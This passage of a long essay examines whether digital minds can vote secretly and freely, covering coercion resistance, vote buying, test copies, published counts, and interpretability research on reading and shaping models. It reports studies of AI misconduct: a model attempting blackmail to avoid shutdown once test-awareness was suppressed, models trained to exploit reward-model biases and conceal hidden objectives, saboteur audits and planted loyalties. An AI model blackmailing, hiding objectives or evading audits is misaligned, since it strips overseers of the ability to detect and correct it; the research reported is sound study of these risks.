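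The same conclusion holds for any counter-strategy, not just fake credentials. Küsters and Truderung, in *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009), define evasion as successful only if what the coercer sees is consistent with the voter having obeyed. An operator who sees everything the mind thinks and does can tell evading from obeying unless the mind does exactly the same thing in both cases, in which case it has not evaded. Any counter-strategy that gets the mind's real choice counted therefore gives the operator an advantage of 1, the highest possible.

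Küsters and Truderung also found that to test whether a system resists coercion, one often needs to consider only a voter running a simple program that forwards every message to the coercer and follows the coercer's replies. A human voter can pretend to run that program while doing something else, but a digital mind under full observation can't, because the operator sees its thoughts whatever it decides to do.

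An operator that only reads a mind's memory may leave its vote intact, but the mind may suffer for its choice afterwards. If the operator also copies the mind's voting credential, the operator can cast the vote itself. Loki's design assumes that nobody can submit a ballot in a voter's name without her noticing. That may be reasonable if she has to use an identity card that she carries. But a digital mind's signing key would probably be data on its operator's hardware, and the operator could use the key while the mind was paused.

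### Before, during and after the vote

Few operators may be able to read a mind's whole state all the time, and the protection a voter has depends on when they can read it. The table assumes the operator reads the whole state, but only at the time shown.

| When the operator reads | What it finds | What still protects the mind |
|---|---|---|
| Before registration | Opinions and plans | Fake credentials and re-voting, although the operator may predict the vote |
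| Between registration and voting | The real credential as well | A new credential issued after the reading |
| During voting | The choice as the mind makes it | A later vote with a new credential |
| After voting closes | The memory of the choice | Only the loss of that memory; the vote still counts |
| Continuously | Everything | None of these methods |

Credentials that last for several elections, like those in TRIP, would work poorly for digital minds because one full reading of the mind would expose every later vote until the registrar replaced the credential. The registrar could instead issue a new credential for each election, as late as possible, but this helps only if the operator doesn't read the mind again.

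Reading a mind's memory after the election cannot change the count, but a mind that expects to be read will take that into account before voting. A coercer who looks away from a human voter for ten minutes loses the chance to see what she did, whereas an operator can recover those ten minutes later from the mind's memory. Occasional reading can therefore give the operator as much control as continuous reading, if the memory lasts until the next inspection. Re-voting fails for the same reason. The mind could replace its vote just before the deadline and the new vote would count, but the next inspection would reveal the switch.

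A mind might hide its vote by deleting its memory of it, or by replacing that memory with a false one of having obeyed. This could work if the operator reads its memory only occasionally. But the mind would need control over its own storage, which the operator might not allow, and the gap in its records might reveal what it had done. It would be safer to vote on an independent host (hardware the operator doesn't control) and erase the memory before returning.

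A mind can keep more secrets from an operator who can read only part of it. If the operator can see its messages but not its internal states, the mind is in much the same position as a human with a coercer looking over her shoulder, and a fake credential could work. How much of an AI system's internal state developers can interpret today is a separate question. An operator might also learn the vote by running a test copy, without understanding the memory.

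A reading method can give an operator control without being accurate. Suppose it flags 52% of minds that disobeyed and 50% of minds that obeyed. The operator can learn almost nothing from a flag about how a particular mind voted, but disobeying still raises the chance of being flagged by 0.02 (the monitoring gap). A mind that would lose 1,000 if flagged, and that values voting its own way at 10, will obey because disobeying adds 20 to its expected loss.

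### A mind that wants to sell its vote

Receipt-freeness has to hold even when voters want to sell their votes, so *Coercion-Resistance and Receipt-Freeness in Electronic Voting* (Delaune, Kremer and Ryan, 2006) assumes that the voter cooperates with the coercer. Bernhard and colleagues mention an election in the Dominican Republic where people openly sold their voting credentials.

A voter who can prove her vote is much cheaper to bribe. If the monitoring gap is 0.005, her vote changes her chance of being paid by only half a percentage point. A buyer would then have to offer more than 2,000 to persuade her to give up a preference worth 10. If she can prove how she voted, he needs to offer only a little more than 10. Forster warned in 1872 that if some voters could prove their votes, patrons could demand proof from all of them, and the same could happen with digital minds.

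A digital mind could try to prove its vote by opening its state to a vote buyer. It would have to show its memory of registering and voting as well as its credential, because the buyer couldn't tell from the credential alone whether it was real. A careful buyer would still question the memory, since a mind able to edit a copy of itself could forge one. Minds that could forge memories convincingly would therefore be better protected against pressure from buyers. The proof would be much stronger if the operator vouched for the state or tamper-resistant hardware certified it.

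The closest case researchers have studied involves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members govern them by voting through a blockchain, a shared public ledger, often with votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. In 2018 Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels published a post on buying votes in such systems and "the rise of dark DAOs", which *DAO Decentralization* (2023) cites. A dark DAO buys votes using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, to conceal its participants' identities. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) reported that nobody had yet deployed one, but judged that existing technology made it possible. It also concluded that dark DAOs defeat the schemes then available for preventing vote-buying.

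*Liquefaction* (2024) describes key encumbrance, the method that makes the bargain enforceable. An enclave holds a private key and a program decides who may use it and for what, which breaks the usual assumption that a key's owner can use it freely. A briber can then rent the key for one vote, and the owner cannot cast a different vote with it in the meantime, so the briber doesn't need to trust the owner or check afterwards.

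This defeats the fake-credential method, which works because a voter who has promised her vote to a buyer can still use her real credential when she is alone. She can't do that if the real credential is in an enclave under a program the buyer has approved. Someone could encumber a digital mind more thoroughly than a key, though this too is an inference. If the whole mind ran in an enclave that released only a ballot for the buyer's candidate, the buyer could pay in advance with little risk.

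Cryptographers have proposed a countermeasure called a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that a single entity knows the key directly, with no program restricting its use. An election authority could require this proof from every digital voter at registration and again when it votes. This would make keys harder to rent out, but it would not show that the operator had no copy or that the mind holding the key was free to choose. It also would not stop a mind from voting as a buyer asked and then opening its memory to the buyer to get paid.

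## Can a vote be inferred without reading the voter's mind?

An operator that cannot read a mind's memory may still work out how the mind voted. The operator could predict the vote from what else it knows about the mind, run a duplicate and watch what the duplicate chooses, or study the results that election officials publish. Encrypting the ballot does not prevent this, because none of these methods requires decrypting it.

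### Predicting a vote from other data

*Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot* (Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt, 2022) argues that prediction has already weakened ballot secrecy for many human voters. If an AI system can infer a person's vote accurately enough for others to punish or shun her for it, she suffers just as she would under open voting.

In a hypothetical case, a tenant called Mary has a Catholic landlord who hires a data company after a referendum on banning same-sex marriage. The company checks the public voter list to see whether Mary voted, then combines that record with her social media posts and purchased consumer data. It reports a 92% chance that she voted against the ban. In one version of the story, the other tenants stop speaking to her. In another, the landlord evicts her on a pretext, such as a trivially late rent payment.

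The 92% is hypothetical, and the real figures that Mainz and colleagues cite vary widely. Kristensen and colleagues predicted voting intentions in a multi-party system with 60–70% accuracy from Facebook likes alone. Idan and Feigenbaum reached 82.5% for the 2016 US presidential election. The highest figure, 97%, comes from a tool built by The Economist and YouGov. It is the estimated chance that a black, atheist, college-educated woman in a Midwestern city, with several other details specified, would choose the Democrats. Black women vote heavily Democratic, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the tool would predict other people's votes. All these results date from 2017 to 2019 and are a poor guide to what current AI systems can do.

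One objection is that voters can still deny a guess about how they voted. Mainz and colleagues accept that no such prediction is certain, so they do not claim that AI has made vote-buying possible. They reply that Mary's neighbours don't need certainty, because they would treat her the same whether the prediction was 92% or 99.1% likely to be right. That is plausible for neighbours, who lose little if they are wrong. An employer who would have to replace a skilled worker has more reason to care about the 8% chance of error. An operator that could replace a mind by copying another might care very little about it.

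Under the obedience model, the company's prediction gives Mary no reason to change her vote. Her posts and purchases would have been the same if she had secretly voted for the ban, and the company would still have reported 92%. Her chance of punishment doesn't depend on her actual vote, so the monitoring gap is zero. She does have a reason to hide her opinions online or to abstain, since a landlord who punishes only people he believes voted the wrong way would leave her alone if she didn't vote. Prediction could therefore help a patron keep his opponents away from the polls even where it couldn't make them switch sides.

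Predicting a vote creates a monitoring gap if the prediction uses evidence that the vote itself affects, such as what the voter says afterwards. A prediction can also support a bluff, as the guesses of Argentina's party brokers do.

An operator would probably have far better data about a digital mind than any company has about Mary, including everything the mind had written or done on its hardware. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI might model someone's inner thoughts so accurately from public behaviour that it violated their privacy "merely by thinking". They also point out that when an AI has many copies, the behaviour of some provides a large dataset for predicting what the others will do.

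### Running a test copy

A test copy is a duplicate of a mind, run to see how the original will vote. The operator copies the mind's current state, shows the duplicate a ballot and records its choice. The operator does not need to understand how the mind stores its opinions. A coercion-resistant voting system would not prevent this, because it hides the original's ballot, while the operator watches the duplicate's. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar danger, in which someone experiments on exact copies to find a mind's psychological weaknesses and then exploits those weaknesses in every copy.

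Suppose that a test copy agrees with its original 95% of the time. This figure is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement. An operator tests 1,000 minds in a two-candidate election and flags every mind whose copy votes against the operator's candidate. How far it can trust a flag depends on how many minds really vote that way:

| Minds voting against the operator | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
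|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |

If only 20 minds dissent, most of the flagged minds are loyal. An operator that punished every flagged mind would harm 49 loyal minds to catch 19 dissenters. It could still decide that this was worthwhile, particularly if it could pause or delete the flagged minds before the vote.

The threat of a test could also change how the original votes, though this is less obvious. A mind that knows it is the original might reason as Mary could and vote as it likes, because it cannot alter the choice the copy has already made. But a careful operator would give the copy the same experiences as the original, so neither could tell which it was. Suppose a mind thinks it equally likely to be the copy or the original, and cares about the original's fate in either case. The original stands to lose 1,000 if the copy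 disobeys. Disobeying adds 0.5 × 1,000, or 500, to the original's expected loss, because the mind may be the copy whose choice the operator is watching. Obeying leads to a loss of 10 only if the mind is the original, so the expected loss is 5 and the mind obeys. This is an inference from the model, and a mind with a different view of its relation to its copies could decide otherwise.

The 95% agreement would fall if the copy and the original had different information or experiences. A copy made a week before the election will not have heard about a scandal that broke the day before the vote. The original may also have spoken to other voters or changed its mind after further thought. Suppose a fifth of the minds learn something after the test that makes their final choice unrelated to the copy's, so that the two agree only half the time. Overall agreement then falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%,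 or 86%.

Even without new information, an average agreement rate of 95% may hide large differences between voters. The average would be 95% if copies agreed with their originals 99% of the time for the nine-tenths of minds with firm opinions and 59% of the time for the undecided tenth. The test would then reveal committed opponents' votes almost perfectly but predict undecided minds' votes only slightly better than chance.

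An operator could reduce these errors by making the copy just before the mind votes, or by controlling what the mind reads in the meantime. Running many copies would average out random variation in how a mind decides, but it wouldn't correct an error caused by news that all the copies lacked. The operator could also reproduce the vote exactly after the election by rerunning the mind from an earlier saved state, if it had recorded everything the mind saw after that point and the software always gave the same output from the same starting point.

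An election authority might try to make the original's choice harder to reproduce by sending it a message meant only for it. But if the message travelled through the operator's network, the operator could show it to the copy as well. The original would need to learn or think something that the operator could not observe.

### Votes revealed by the published count

Suppose 500 digital minds run on one host and officials publish a separate vote count for that host. If all 500 vote for the same candidate, anyone who knows which minds voted also knows how each one voted. If the count is 499 to 1, an outsider can be 99.8% confident that any particular mind voted with the majority, and the dissenter knows how the other 499 voted.

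The 499 to 1 count does not identify the dissenter, but an operator could use it together with test copies of the voters. If the copies predict votes correctly 95% of the time, they would wrongly flag about 25 of the 499 majority voters and would probably flag the dissenter too. The operator could then narrow its search from 500 minds to about 26.

*Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) measured how often detailed results exposed human votes in Maricopa County, Arizona, where 2,089,563 people voted in the 2020 general election. A ballot has no name on it, but ballot records and the public voter file may both show the precinct, the method of voting and the set of contests on the ballot. If everyone with the same combination chose the same candidate, the records reveal all their votes in that contest.

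The number of voters exposed depended on how finely the county divided its results. A voter counted as exposed if the results revealed even one of their choices among roughly 60 contests. Reporting by precinct alone would have exposed 19 voters, or 0.0009%. The county actually reported by precinct and voting method, which could have exposed 1,088. Releasing every anonymous ballot would have raised the number to 3,492, or 0.17%.

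The risk fell mostly on people in unusual groups. About 86% of the 3,492 voters had cast either a provisional ballot or a ballot limited to federal offices. Officials offer provisional ballots when they cannot immediately confirm that someone may vote. These two types made up only 0.6% of all ballots. Digital minds might also be an unusual group if officials gave them their own ballot type or voting method.

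Kuriwaki and colleagues also give a formula for the number of voters a unanimous result will expose on average. A reporting unit is a group of voters whose results officials publish together. If N people vote in a unit and each independently chooses candidate h with probability w_h, then

expected number exposed = N × (the sum of w_h^N over all candidates)

The table applies the formula to two-candidate contests. The more lopsided cases are meant to suggest a host full of minds with similar values.

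| Voters in the unit | 70% support for the leader | 99% support | 99.9% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 16 | 20 |
| 500 | Almost 0 | 3 | 303 |
| 5,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 34 |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

A unit of 20 is enough to protect most human voters in an ordinary contest, but minds that share a designer may need a unit hundreds of times larger. The formula also assumes that voters choose independently. Copies of one mind may not, which would make a unanimous result even more likely.

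An operator that already knew how some of the minds voted could learn more from the count than an outsider. If it was sure that 480 of the 500 had voted for its candidate, and the result was 480 to 20, it would know that the other 20 had all voted against that candidate.

Officials can hide small groups by merging them. Germany combines any precinct with fewer than 50 votes with another, and some American states withhold details for groups below a threshold, which ranges from 5 to 30 votes. In Maricopa County, Kuriwaki and colleagues found that a threshold of 31 would have prevented every exposure, but would also have obscured the records of more than 11,000 voters who were not at risk. They also warn that merging results after the count does not hide the original results from the officials who counted them. That would matter if the government operated the digital minds.

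*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) proposes leaving some ballots unopened. Officials would open encrypted ballots in random order until they had strong statistical evidence of who had won. If a coercer had demanded a vote that did not appear, the voter could again deny disobeying by claiming that her ballot was among those unopened. But the patron may still have a good idea of how people voted. If officials opened 100 of 500 ballots and all agreed, the chance of that happening with 14 or more dissenters would have been less than 5%. The method also leaves few ballots unopened when the contest is close.

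### India's dispute over pooled counts

A patron can use local vote counts to punish a whole community without knowing how any one member voted. Indian officials count each electronic voting machine separately, so candidates learn how every polling station voted. Open's *Totaliser in Indian Elections* describes how a politician could threaten an area's roads, water or welfare before an election, then check the local result to see whether the threat worked.

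A totaliser would add up the votes from about 14 voting machines before anyone saw the separate results. According to Hindustan Times' *The machine that hides how your booth voted*, India's Election Commission first asked the government to allow it in 2008. The rules already let the Commission mix paper ballots from different polling stations where it fears reprisals. In 2013 its head cited complaints that parties had threatened areas where they did badly. These complaints are evidence of the danger but not of how common it was. A group of ministers rejected the totaliser in 2016, arguing that local results helped parties direct development work to places where they had performed poorly.

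The Commission's lawyers still supported the device in January 2018 (Supreme Court of India, 2018), but on 31 August 2026 the Commission told the court that India should not introduce it at present. Candidates' agents receive a record of how many votes each machine took and can compare it with the number counted. Pooling the machines' counts would prevent that comparison, and an error in one machine could go unnoticed in the total.

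The court asked the government for its position the next day. Jain and Anjum (2026) report in *Why Can't Totalizer Method Be Used To Count Votes* that the Chief Justice questioned what democracy would gain from a less transparent count, while Justice Bagchi called the totaliser a good tool in principle. Saxena (2026) writes in *What Is Your View On Introduction Of Totalisers For Counting Votes* that the judges were considering the totaliser as an exception for places with a demonstrable risk of reprisals, not necessarily as a replacement for local counts.

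The Commission's objection would be weaker in an electronic election whose total the public could verify. Jamroga and colleagues describe systems that add up encrypted votes and decrypt only the result. If the public could check that addition, officials would not need to publish a separate count for each host to show that the total was right.

A threat against all the digital minds on a host might also work better than a threat against a village. A villager can reason that her own vote will hardly change the local result, but copies that expect to vote the same way might each treat the host's result as depending on their own choice.

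### Ballots matched to voters

A vote can sometimes be inferred from records alone. In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, Springer, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that a flaw in some ballot scanners made it possible to link voters to their ballots in Georgia's May 2026 primary. He says that two sets of public files were enough to identify the ballots of about 1% of the early in-person voters he analysed. With additional public records, he matched most of the 650 early in-person voters in Heard County to specific ballots, and he reports similar results for 1,860 voters at a polling place in Cherokee County. A corrected version of the software had been available since March 2023.

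These are Springer's own claims. A commenter on his post objected that Springer could not confirm the matches without exposing how a real person had voted. But a patron may act on an unconfirmed match, and the public files single out a small share of voters even without the additional records.

Other officials have faced the same conflict between ballot secrecy and public access to records. Unnamed sources cited by the Texas Tribune said the Texas Secretary of State's office knew that people could use public information to link a ballot to its voter. In Arizona, an appeals court upheld Maricopa County's refusal to release its individual ballot records from 2024, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Arizona Court of Appeals affirms denial of public records request*.

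An operator would be well placed to exploit any such flaw, because it would have an exact log of when each of its minds contacted the election server. The election authority would have to make sure that nothing in its ballot records could be matched to that log.

### What larger reporting units can prevent

If officials mixed the votes of 500 minds on one host with those of 20,000 other people before counting, the published result would reveal very little about the 500. An operator could no longer see that its minds had voted unanimously, or punish the whole host for a bad result. Larger counting units would also leave fewer people whose ballots stand out because nobody else in the unit voted in the same way. They would not fix a flaw that links individual ballots to their voters.

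Combining votes into larger units does little to prevent prediction, since the operator already has the data it needs about each mind. It also cannot stop the operator from running a test copy of a mind on the operator's own hardware and watching how the copy votes. The operator needs no information from the election authority to do this, so the number of votes combined makes no difference.

Pooling votes could still make a test copy less useful. Suppose the copies of 500 minds split 438 to 62, and officials then report the host's real result as 440 to 60. The operator learns that its tests are probably accurate and can rely on them more next time. If officials didn't report the host's result separately, the operator would lose that check, though it could still compare its copies' choices with other choices it saw the originals make.

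## How far can developers read and shape AI systems today?

An operator can run a test copy of a digital mind without knowing how it works internally, but would need some understanding of its workings to read a vote directly or determine it in advance. Most of the current evidence on this comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. Their political answers are not votes, and they may not be minds, so anything the experiments suggest about digital minds is an inference.

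### Reading a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Whoever runs the model can record all these numbers exactly. Working out what they mean is hard, and is the aim of a field called interpretability.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations at layer ℓ for the token at position t. The researchers calculated how a small change in them would alter the final layer at that position and at later positions t′, and averaged the result over 1,000 sample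 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

They then multiply the model's current activations by J(ℓ) and convert the result into a score for every token, the same way the model converts its final layer into output. The highest-scoring tokens form a ranked list of words. Because J(ℓ) is an average over many texts, the list reflects the words the model is generally disposed to produce, including some it never produces in the text at hand.

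In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's readout just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, the model answered "rugby". The lens had therefore found something the model was using to produce its answer.

It can also recover steps that a model never writes down. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout of its middle layers. Replacing the spider pattern with one for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers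 doubled the strength of the change. These rates measure how often edits to a model worked, not how often an operator would read its choice correctly.

A digital mind might try to hide its vote by not thinking about it. Sonnet 4.5 did badly at a similar task. Gurnee and colleagues told it not to think about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out an unrelated sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but in nearly every trial the forbidden concept appeared among the top five words in the readout at some point. Telling models to "ignore" a concept worked better, but still left it more visible than if nobody had mentioned it.

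The lens has large gaps. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers could not make sense of some readouts from later layers. It also lists words without showing how they relate. If a readout contained both candidates' names and the word "vote", an operator might not be able to tell which candidate the mind had chosen.

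Much of a model's processing also bypasses the patterns that the lens detects, which make up at most a tenth of the variation in its activations. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it called the language French but continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. By analogy, the lens might find little trace of a decision in a mind that always votes for the same party, although its operator could easily predict its vote.

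Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an openly available model. Anthropic also says the experiments do not show that Claude has experiences.

### When a model's words and activations disagree

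A model's text can be a poor guide to its activations, so an operator who relies on what a mind says or writes could misread it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, committing it to the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout of its activations, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they started the reply with a factual error, or with a preference that plainly did not fit the person described, the model defended it only 3% of the time.

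The researchers interpret the "BUT" as the model's unstated objection. If they are right, the text alone would have misled a reader about the model's earlier preference, but the lens would have offered a clue to it.

In a second experiment relevant to test copies, Sonnet 4.5 was placed in a staged scenario as an email assistant. It discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The model identified the situation as a test in its written reasoning in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then suppressed the activation patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". After that, the model identified the test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

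A test copy of a digital mind might likewise vote differently if it suspected it was being tested, so its vote would be a less reliable guide to the original's. But an operator able to suppress that suspicion, as these researchers did, could remove much of the error.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Finding a hidden objective is harder than finding a particular thought, because the auditor may not know what to look for. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. It might add chocolate to a recipe because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective.

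Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 even when the prompt was a simple multiplication, and never appeared in a version trained without the hidden objective. But unlike an auditor of an unfamiliar model, the researchers already knew the objective and therefore which words to count.

AuditBench tested auditing on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. The behaviours included scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Combining two methods of implanting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to admit to it gave 56 models. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per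 run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many passages of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many replies that the tool had started for the model | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to activations intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

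In the best tools, which did not need access to activations, a second AI system wrote varied openings and the investigator studied how the model continued them. Tools that used activations raised average success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did slightly worse than conversation alone on models with the stronger training against admission. Across all tools, success averaged only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned its behaviour from example conversations and then received that stronger training.

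Reading activations sometimes revealed a political slant. On one model with the implanted scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, an AI system trained to describe activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two of the tools that only prompted the model.

Asking the models about their behaviour became almost useless once they had been trained to conceal it. In a blog post about the same project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions at first admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, and models that had learned it from example conversations did so on about 9%. After stronger training to conceal it, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%. If a creator had trained a digital mind this way, an election official could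 learn little by asking whether it had a hidden loyalty.

Real hidden objectives could be easier or harder to find than deliberately implanted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that a narrow, implanted behaviour may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually, but they also expect more capable investigators to make better use of the tools.

Auditors have done better against models that make no attempt at concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Auditors who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

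False alarms matter for voting because they narrow the monitoring gap. AuditBench's success rates don't account for false alarms, and they measure performance on a different task. An operator trying to find out how a digital mind voted would have an easier job than AuditBench's auditors in one respect, because it would know the question and the candidates' names. It could also calibrate its method on copies whose choices it had already seen.

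Operators can reliably record a model's activations but can only partly interpret them. Current methods recover some concepts and intermediate steps, and find some hidden objectives. Nobody knows how accurately these methods could identify a single political choice in a digital mind that was trying to conceal it. Even a method with low accuracy could influence the choice of a mind that has a great deal to lose.

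### Shifting political answers

The simplest way to change a model's political answers is to tell it what role to play. Researchers often measure the result with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that telling models to play a right-wing authoritarian moved every tested model in that direction. Telling them to play a left-wing libertarian had mixed effects on the smaller models' economic answers, but moved all the models with at least 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) towards left-wing libertarian views. These instructions don't change the parameters, so an operator can add one before a question and remove it afterwards.

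Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes a model's parameters. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation checks. The model's positions on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste shifted in the same direction, while its general abilities remained intact.

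Showing the model a few of the same examples in a prompt predicted the direction in which fine-tuning would shift its answers, but fine-tuning shifted them further. After fine-tuning, some answers endorsed political violence or claims linking race to IQ. Graham and colleagues had moved the model in the direction they intended, but also to positions far outside their training material. A creator could presumably give a mind a general political leaning without writing any instructions about elections.

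Training on material with no political content can also change a model's political answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one copy of an open model to support coastal American sports teams and another to support southern ones. They expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, but two results did not fit that split. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, but both new versions occasionally gave 1. Both also often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, compared with 5 for the original.

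Developers can change a model's political answers without retraining it. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers altered the output of selected attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, while the models were running. This moved the models' answers towards a chosen ideology in several languages. An operator with the same control over a digital mind might be able to make such a change just before the mind voted and undo it afterwards, leaving the mind's stored values unchanged.

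In a non-political experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed that changing a model's internal activations can directly change its choice. They gave the model a record of earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last result had made it either happy or sad. The model repeated A after the happy result and switched to B after the sad one. When the researchers swapped the activation patterns for repeating and switching, both choices reversed.

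Changes to activations have side effects too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how changing each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. The side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening one behaviour might increase a second, while strengthening the second reduced the first. The researchers also developed a way to predict these effects, which could help an operator avoid the more noticeable ones.

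### What political tests measure

Some apparent changes in a model's politics may come from the test itself. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores regardless of what the training material contained. In Llama 3, control material significantly shifted social scores on 100% of the tasks, compared with 75% for the target material. A changed score is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed the opinions in its training data. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) sampled 300 test configurations for each combination of model, numerical precision and assigned political role, partly to measure how much language, wording and answer format affect the scores.

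The political choices models generate can also depend on the ballot format. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) had models simulate human voters and compared their choices under different ballot formats. Human choices were 97.1% consistent across formats, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o Mini. Although these are older models and they were imitating other people, the result is a good reason not to treat a single political answer as a settled preference.

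Developers have their own tests of political balance. Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" method covers 60 broad categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) asks a model to argue for and against each item in pairs such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and measures whether its tone and practical help are consistent across the pair. This test can expose a model that outputs statements of neutrality but writes a better case for one side. It does not test whether the model would favour its creator in a rare situation the prompts don't cover.

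### Planted loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. It cites a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a single person's opinions can influence a widely used system's political answers, though it does not by itself show that anyone planted a loyalty.

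Researchers have planted a loyalty to a politician in test models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that auditors without access to the models' internals seldom detected the loyalty. They did somewhat better when they knew whom to suspect, and they could find evidence by checking the training data. This suggests that an election authority might learn more from a creator's training records than from interviewing digital voters. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as open questions whether interpretability can detect such loyalties and whether developers can remove them.

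### How lasting and precise is the shaping?

Unwanted behaviour may persist in some settings after retraining. Gurnee and colleagues describe a model that was built to cheat on programming tasks and generalised to broader misbehaviour. After its developers gave it safety training, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked more independently on code. Retraining a digital mind to remove a political loyalty might similarly work in interviews but fail elsewhere.

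Training can also change behavior that it doesn't directly reward. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. Nobody asked it to reflect during the later tests, but on one of them its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing the ethical concepts that the training had added to its activations raised the score to 0.22. A creator might therefore influence how a mind votes by training it to explain its principles in a particular way, without training it on voting.

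Developers can reliably move a model's political answers in a broad direction, but they can control the change only partly, because it may spread to other subjects or produce extreme positions. No one knows how long an installed loyalty would last in a digital mind that kept learning, heard opposing arguments and perhaps discovered what its creator had done.

A creator may not need to shape minds very precisely, because it can discard failed attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to train a loyal voter has a 30% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is 97%. The creator could identify a loyal voter by testing copies of each mind, then duplicate it thousands of times. It would then have no need to read the copies' votes. Whether values selected this way could still be the mind's own is a separate question.

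## Is a vote free if the voter's values were designed?

Suppose a data-centre company creates minds that oppose taxes on computing hardware, and the state later holds a referendum on such a tax. The minds vote no in perfect secrecy, and nobody has threatened them, paid them or read their memories. They already want what the company wants, which corresponds to a negative c in the obedience model. Secrecy may even help the company, since outsiders can't see that all its minds voted the same way.

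Philosophers have written a great deal about autonomy, or what makes a judgement a person's own, mostly with human beings in mind. Those who write about AI have concentrated on designed servants. Applying their arguments to designed voters is an inference, and a patron might still control a vote that expresses a mind's own judgement.

### Engineered consent

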